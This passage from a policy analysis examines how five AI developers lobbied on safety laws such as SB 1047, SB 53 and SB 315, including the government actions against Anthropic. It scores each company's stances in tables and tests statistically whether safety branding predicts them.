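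The most direct evidence linking the ban to Anthropic's support for regulation comes from Amodei. In a leaked memo to staff, he partly attributed the administration's hostility to the fact that "we have supported AI regulation, which is against their agenda", according to Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*. He also cited Anthropic's warnings about jobs, its limits on military use and its failure to praise Trump. Amodei had dealt with these officials for months, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was writing to his own employees just after losing a major customer, and had a reason to attribute the loss to Anthropic's principles.

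The terms of Hegseth's ultimatum are stronger evidence against the link. Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting "all lawful uses", and Hegseth did not ask it to change its position on state laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes months of emails about surveillance and weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic differed from the Pentagon's other suppliers. Before the dispute, the government kept buying from Anthropic even after the company fought the moratorium and endorsed SB 53.

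Older resentment of Anthropic's support for regulation may still have made the punishment harsher. The Pentagon could have bought from another company instead, and the district court concluded that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. In his announcement, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Sacks had earlier called it "woke". The similar wording is weak evidence of a connection, since Trump uses such language about many opponents.

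Amodei's memo may also have made things worse. Semafor reported that the White House was looking for a way to de-escalate until the memo leaked, and that the leak encouraged officials to carry out their threat. But the leak came on a Wednesday, apparently 4 March, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) dates Hegseth's formal determination to 3 March. If both dates are right, the leak could have hardened officials' attitude but couldn't have caused the determination. Amodei later apologised for the memo, according to Fortune (2026).

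### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more dangerous Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

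The order cited national security. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found the weakness and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had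 expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos by about 50 after the government approved it, and officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China.

This history makes planned retaliation over regulation unlikely, because the security agencies had their own reasons to act and the immediate trigger came from a company with billions invested in Anthropic. By the end of June the administration had also restricted OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*), even though OpenAI had much better relations with the White House. Sam Altman had sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting earlier that month.

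Hostility could still have affected how officials treated Anthropic. They gave the company 90 minutes to respond and acted against it first, although it said a rival's model had the same weakness. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed it, so the reasons for the order were harder to check.

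Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, blamed Anthropic's own publicity. He argued that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it eventually. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* similarly argued that Anthropic had stressed Fable's safety so heavily that the government was surprised when someone got past the safeguards. If they are right, the order was partly a result of safety branding, and a company could face the same result without ever supporting a law.

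In line with its position on regulation, Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The lack of such a process was hurting its business at the time, so the statement is not strong evidence that it would welcome a regulator's veto in general.

### What Anthropic gained

The best-documented gain is influence over legislation. California's legislators at least partly adopted 11 of Anthropic's 15 requests on SB 1047, and Illinois's amendments to SB 315 drew on its recommendations. But companies can also change a bill without supporting it. Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns.

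Anthropic's business grew quickly despite the hostility. Albergotti put its value at $60 billion in May 2025, and a funding round about a year later valued it at $965 billion, a sixteenfold increase. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, called it the world's most valuable startup. This growth doesn't show that customers rewarded the company for backing regulation, and its value might have risen further without the political disputes.

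The timing of Anthropic's SB 53 endorsement is also evidence against a large effect on customers. Amodei wrote that the company's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, too late to explain most of that increase.

The evidence on reputation is mostly anecdotal. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, defended Anthropic after Sacks's attack. Admirers chalked encouraging messages outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2026, but Semafor attributes their enthusiasm to the company's stand on surveillance. The only evidence on recruitment is Albergotti's suggestion that researchers might find the company more principled, and he gives no hiring figures. A proper test would compare job applications, or the share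 of candidates who accepted offers, before and after Anthropic took a position on a bill.

Anthropic may also benefit from the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026, since it had paid a group that supported many of the party's candidates, but this is speculation so far. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Anthropic has had several. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, might be receptive to Anthropic's proposals, but neither the caucus nor the planned examination is a favour to the company.

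### What opponents of regulation paid

Opposing regulation can also cause trouble inside a company. In the clearest example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew the second half of a $50 million commitment to the political network Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, although the immediate loss fell on the network. The employees' open letter supporting SB 1047 had revealed similar disagreement in 2024, though people from Anthropic signed it too.

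OpenAI's best-known public backlash came when it made a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost its own. Many users accused OpenAI of giving in to the administration, according to Futurism. They were reacting to the possible military use of its models, so their anger is poor evidence of the political damage OpenAI suffered for opposing SB 1047 or seeking an exemption from SB 53.

Opposing regulation has not clearly led to official scrutiny either. The European Commission questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and has not visibly punished Meta for rejecting the Code of Practice. Democrats in Congress have promised oversight of Elon Musk and of ties between the White House and the technology industry, but Musk's other companies and his support for Republicans would explain their interest in him. Google relied mostly on trade associations to oppose state bills, which gave critics fewer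 statements to hold against it. It is unclear whether any of the four companies lost staff or customers because of their positions on safety laws.

### How much the costs reveal about Anthropic

A company's losses from backing regulation are evidence of its sincerity only if it could have expected them when it acted. Anthropic had little reason in 2025 to expect that endorsing state laws would lead to a ban on Claude or an order against Fable 5. Counting the full loss from either event would greatly exaggerate the losses it knowingly risked by backing regulation.

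But Anthropic knew it was taking some risk. Suppose a federal ban would cost it $2 billion. If endorsing SB 53 raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point, the expected cost was $20 million, and if by ten points, $200 million. Even the lower figure is much larger than the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. The endorsement was therefore a stronger signal than one would think judging by the law's small compliance costs alone, though nobody can tell how large the political risk was.

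Anthropic's repeated support for regulation is better evidence than any single event. It endorsed SB 53 after the White House had shown its anger over the moratorium, and it gave $20 million to Public First Action a few months after Sacks's attack. But Anthropic had less to lose politically after its break with the Pentagon, because little goodwill remained. Its SB 315 testimony and second $20 million gift both came after that break. The testimony mainly risked making a bad relationship slightly worse, though the gift still cost Anthropic money.

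OpenAI also took less political risk by testifying for SB 315 in May 2026 than Anthropic had taken in 2025. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) reports that by then Sacks had left his post as AI czar and the administration was considering a formal government review of new models. The White House later made the review voluntary, but supporting regulation no longer meant opposing everything the administration wanted.

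The political costs make Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its endorsement of SB 53 moderately credible signals. A company that wanted only good publicity could have praised transparency in general terms and avoided a fight with the government that was buying its products. But a company might also have accepted that fight in the hope of attracting researchers and being in a better position under the next president.

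## Whether safety branding predicts the positions

Safety branding correctly predicts the most supportive of the five developers, Anthropic, and the least supportive, Meta. It poorly predicts the positions of the three in between. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 more strongly than Meta did, Google's record is almost the same as Meta's, and xAI comes second mainly because it took no position on most of the laws.

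### All the cases in one table

The developers appear from left to right in order of safety branding. Stance scores run from −2 (active opposition) to +2 (active support), and levels of bindingness from 0 to 3. "TA" means the company opposed a bill only through a trade association. Opposing a proposal that would have removed a binding rule counts as positive.

| Law or proposal | Level | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
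|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models, US, 2023 | 3, but no bill | No known position | Recommended them, May | Preferred existing regulators, May | Not yet launched | No known position |
| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | 3 | 0, silent | −1, Sept 2022 | −1, 2022–2023 | 0, silent | −1, 2023 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 3 | +1, 21 Aug | −2, 21 Aug | −1, by Aug | 0, silent | −1, June |
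| Overriding state laws, US, 2025 | Removes state rules | +2, from May | −2, March | −2, early 2025 | 0, silent | −2, early 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | 0 (the Act is 3) | +2, 21 July | +2, 11 July | +1, 30 July | +1, 31 July | −2, 18 July |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 1 | +2, 8 Sept | −1, 11 Aug | −1, TA | 0, silent | −1, TA; +1 after the vote |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | 1 | 0, silent | 0, silent | −1, TA | 0, silent | −1, TA |
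| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Removes liability | +2, April | −2, from Feb | 0, silent | 0, silent | 0, silent |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | 2 | +2, May | +2, May | −1, TA | 0, silent | −1, TA |
| FRONTIER Act, US, 2026 | 3 | Unscored; circulated its own draft, Sept | Unscored; praised an earlier draft, June | No known position | No known position | No known position |

The text of New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta opposed the act through three groups, Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, and that groups with ties to Google called it overly broad. Jack Clark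 of Anthropic also criticized it, but the company has no known position on it.

California's SB 813 has no row because it doesn't bind developers. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the version California passed in September 2026 requires organizations that want to be official AI verifiers to get a state designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one.

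### Ranking the developers by support

Adding up the scores would be misleading, so the table below compares two developers at a time and counts the laws on which each was more supportive. Of the eight scored laws, those not counted for either developer are ties. The table uses Meta's score on SB 53 from before the vote.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic against | 5–0 | 8–0 | 6–0 | 8–0 |
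| xAI against | 5–2 | 6–0 | | 7–0 |
| OpenAI against | | 3–2 | | 3–2 |
| Google against | | | | 1–0 |

The resulting order is Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta. It differs from the branding ranking only in placing xAI two places higher. A random order would match the branding ranking at least this closely about 12% of the time.

Several scores are open to dispute. The next table changes one of them at a time.

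| Change | New order |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's SB 1047 letter counts as neutral | Same |
| OpenAI's SB 53 letter counts as no stance | Same |
| Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act counts as Anthropic's opposition | Same |
| Musk's post on SB 1047 counts as xAI's qualified support | Same |
| Meta's praise of SB 53 after the vote replaces its earlier score | Meta draws level with OpenAI and Google |
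| The EU Code is left out | OpenAI, Google and Meta tie for third |
| Trade associations' positions don't count | Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| xAI is left out because silence commits nobody | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |

The best-known disputes are over Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 and OpenAI's on SB 53, but the developers' order is the same however those disputes are resolved. Whether trade associations' positions are counted matters far more. If they aren't, OpenAI falls to last place, and a random order would match the branding ranking at least as well 41% of the time.

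There is a good case for counting the associations' positions, since Google and Meta could have disowned CCIA's opposition. Two of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that larger corporations may have more control over their associations' decisions. Ignoring the associations would also penalize OpenAI for opposing bills in its own name when Google and Meta left that to their associations.

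The EU Code is a weaker basis for ranking developers, because signing it was probably the easiest way to comply with the AI Act. It is also the only one of the eight laws that distinguishes Google from Meta.

### Where branding fits and where it fails

Anthropic fits the pattern that safety branding would predict, since it was the most supportive developer, or tied for most supportive, on all eight laws. Meta fits nearly as well, as the only one of the five developers to refuse every part of the EU Code. But Meta ranks last by only a narrow margin, and branding would not have predicted that Google would be so close to it.

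OpenAI's positions are harder to explain by its branding, because it moved toward supporting binding safety laws as its safety branding weakened. In August 2024 it was the only one of the five to oppose SB 1047 outright. It then dropped the word "safe" from its mission statement, and in May 2026 it testified in favor of compulsory audits.

OpenAI's new support may also be limited to the kind of audit it has already endorsed. The Massachusetts Senate has considered a proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. This goes further than Illinois's SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company kept its own promises. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, presumably because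 Anthropic viewed it more favourably. The proposal isn't scored here because this report counts only registered positions, not reported splits.

Google DeepMind's safety branding is a poor guide to how Google will lobby, because the people who warn about AI don't run Google. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, signed the extinction statement and has said he would support a pause in frontier development. Sundar Pichai, who heads Google, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute observes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and Google's don't, and it recommends that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments.

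Musk's warnings are an even poorer guide to what xAI does. He posted in favour of SB 1047 in 2024 and told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine companies and got an F. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, though Musk could have funded one without a law. His post may have been sincere, but it required almost nothing of him, and xAI has not endorsed any American safety bill.

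Branding predicts safety practices better than it predicts lobbying. The Index ranks the five in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, which differs from the branding ranking only in the last two places. The two rankings aren't fully independent, because the Index also gives some weight to what companies say about risk.

### How little five companies can prove

By chance, the company with the strongest safety branding would also rank as the most supportive on one law in five. Anthropic alone ranked first on four laws: SB 1047, the override of state laws, SB 53 and SB 3444. If these were independent trials, the probability of this happening by chance would be (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625.

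The four positions aren't independent. Anthropic had the same leaders and investors throughout, and a company that has endorsed one safety bill would look inconsistent if it fought the next. In the extreme case, where all four positions follow from a single decision to be the developer that supports regulation, the probability would be 1 in 5.

A standard correction for correlated observations gives a rough estimate for cases between full independence and perfect correlation. If n observations have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Four laws with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent laws, which makes the probability 0.2 to the power of 1.6, or about 8%. Nobody knows the true correlation. Choosing the four laws after seeing the results also makes the match look more impressive than it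 is.

Without Anthropic, little of the relationship between branding and support remains. From highest to lowest, the other four companies rank xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta on support and OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta on branding. A random order of four companies would match the branding order at least this well 9 times in 24. The data fit two explanations about equally well, one that branding matters and the other that Anthropic is unusual.

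### Low added cost

Another possible explanation is that companies support laws that require what they already do. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with this explanation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their own practices written into law to avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

OpenAI and Google resisted SB 53, and xAI was silent. If cost had decided their positions, OpenAI and Google would have supported the bill, as Anthropic did, and xAI would have objected the most. OpenAI's record fits this explanation especially poorly, because the company sought an exemption from SB 53 and then endorsed the more demanding SB 315.

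Compliance costs help explain which laws developers support. Four of the five signed at least part of the EU Code, which added little to what the Act required, while none supported SB 1047 without reservation. Costs are much less useful for explaining why the companies differ over the same law.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company might also support a law that costs it something, if the law costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They consider a dominant firm that competes with many small ones. A rule that makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to produce leads them to produce less, so the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost:

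increase in rivals' marginal cost × w > increase in own average cost, where w = 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)).

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms expand their output in response. If σ is 40%, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, then w is about 0.55. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by about 55 cents, and the dominant firm profits if its own cost per unit rises by less than that.

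SB 53 and SB 315 don't fit this mechanism well. A safety framework costs about the same to write whether the company answers a million questions a day or a billion, so the laws barely change the cost of one more answer. They could still reduce competition by driving a rival out of business, but that is unlikely. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and smaller companies don't need one.

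The licences that OpenAI recommended in 2023 fit better, and SB 1047 might also fit, because liability can grow with use. But OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted SB 1047, and they had earlier resisted the EU Parliament's rules for foundation models.

The theory also found little support among the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024. Only three discussed attempts to use AI policy against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One thought that companies had not yet earned enough from AI for this to be a goal, but they now have. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, and that reason still holds. Most interviewees worried more that companies would get weak rules or none.

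*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) offers a version of the theory in which the law's supporters don't have to be cynical. Baptists campaign for bars to close on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same law because they sell illegal liquor when the bars are shut. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies the idea to AI, arguing that campaigners focus legislators on potential harms, which gives companies a chance to shape the resulting rules to their advantage.

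SB 53 partly fits this pattern. Encode sponsored the bill out of concern about catastrophe, and Anthropic endorsed it after the audit requirement was removed. Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger, since a company can fear its product and also profit from rules about it. But the bootleggers in Yandle's story support the law, whereas most of the companies that SB 53 binds did not support it, and neither did their trade associations.

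### Open weights, other businesses and politics

Open weights gave Meta its best argument against SB 1047, but they do not seem to explain its overall record. They gave Meta a reason to object mainly to laws that hold a developer responsible for what others do with its model. Yet CCIA also opposed SB 53 and SB 315 on Meta's behalf, and those laws mostly require a company to describe its own precautions and follow them. Google, whose flagship models are closed, has the same scores as Meta on seven of the eight laws.

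Google's and Meta's other businesses explain that similarity more easily. Both companies lobby on advertising, privacy and content moderation, and belong to associations that fight state regulation of all three. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Google may therefore end up opposing a safety bill without consulting anyone at DeepMind. Companies that sell little besides AI should have more varied records, and Anthropic and OpenAI do. But other businesses can't explain why OpenAI sided with Google and Meta until 2025.

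The politics of the moment explains OpenAI's positions best. The company shifted its support from licences to preemption and then to audits after changes in Washington, although it opposed SB 1047 before the new administration took office. If politics drove every developer, they should all have moved in the same direction at about the same time, but Anthropic moved against the administration in 2025, and Google and Meta did not join OpenAI in supporting SB 315.

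In September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all agreed with Amodei's call for slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly implemented. He had a point about incentives, but none of them had endorsed a bill that would have that effect. Agreeing with Amodei's essay didn't commit them to anything, so this episode is weak evidence about what any of them would accept in law.

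None of these explanations accounts for all five companies' positions. Their other businesses could explain Google's and Meta's positions, and politics could explain OpenAI's. The low cost of SB 53 could explain why Anthropic supported it, but not why Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

### Rules that would cost a developer more than its rivals

No developer has clearly backed a rule that would hurt it more than any of its main competitors. OpenAI has come closest, by supporting SB 315's audits and asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. But the audits would probably be at least as hard for xAI, and OpenAI made the request soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, when it needed to repair its reputation.

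Anthropic's endorsements don't meet this standard. A detailed safety framework like Anthropic's gives an auditor more promises to check, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company had already committed to third-party audits. The child safety bill it supported in Illinois would mostly have burdened companies that have more young users. By opposing SB 3444, Anthropic gave up protection that its rivals would have lost too. It has faced more political hostility than its rivals, but that came from its advocacy and not from the laws.

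### Rules that would let a regulator stop a model

Altman recommended such a rule in 2023, when there was no bill, but called prior approval "disastrous" two years later. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is a better example because the bill banned unreasonably dangerous releases, though the company never asked Newsom to sign it.

Anthropic went further in 2026, when it gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill, which leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the Commerce Department should be able to use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Anthropic is the only one of the five developers known to have offered Congress draft legislation that could be used to block its own models.

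The draft still angered many people who want strong safety laws, who complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive after long being seen as the company that promotes safety.

The critics had a reasonable case. The FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court first, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge, possibly with the model still in use. Court review would also protect developers from arbitrary orders, a protection Anthropic had particular reason to want after the government forced Fable 5 offline in June.

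The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft left state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability in place. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. He also thought it was a bad sign that a company would open negotiations with such a weak text.

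Cimino promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. If the final version is weaker than the state laws it overrides, Anthropic will have abandoned the position it took against the moratorium. Even with a negative score for that, Anthropic would rank first among the five developers, ahead of OpenAI by five laws to one.
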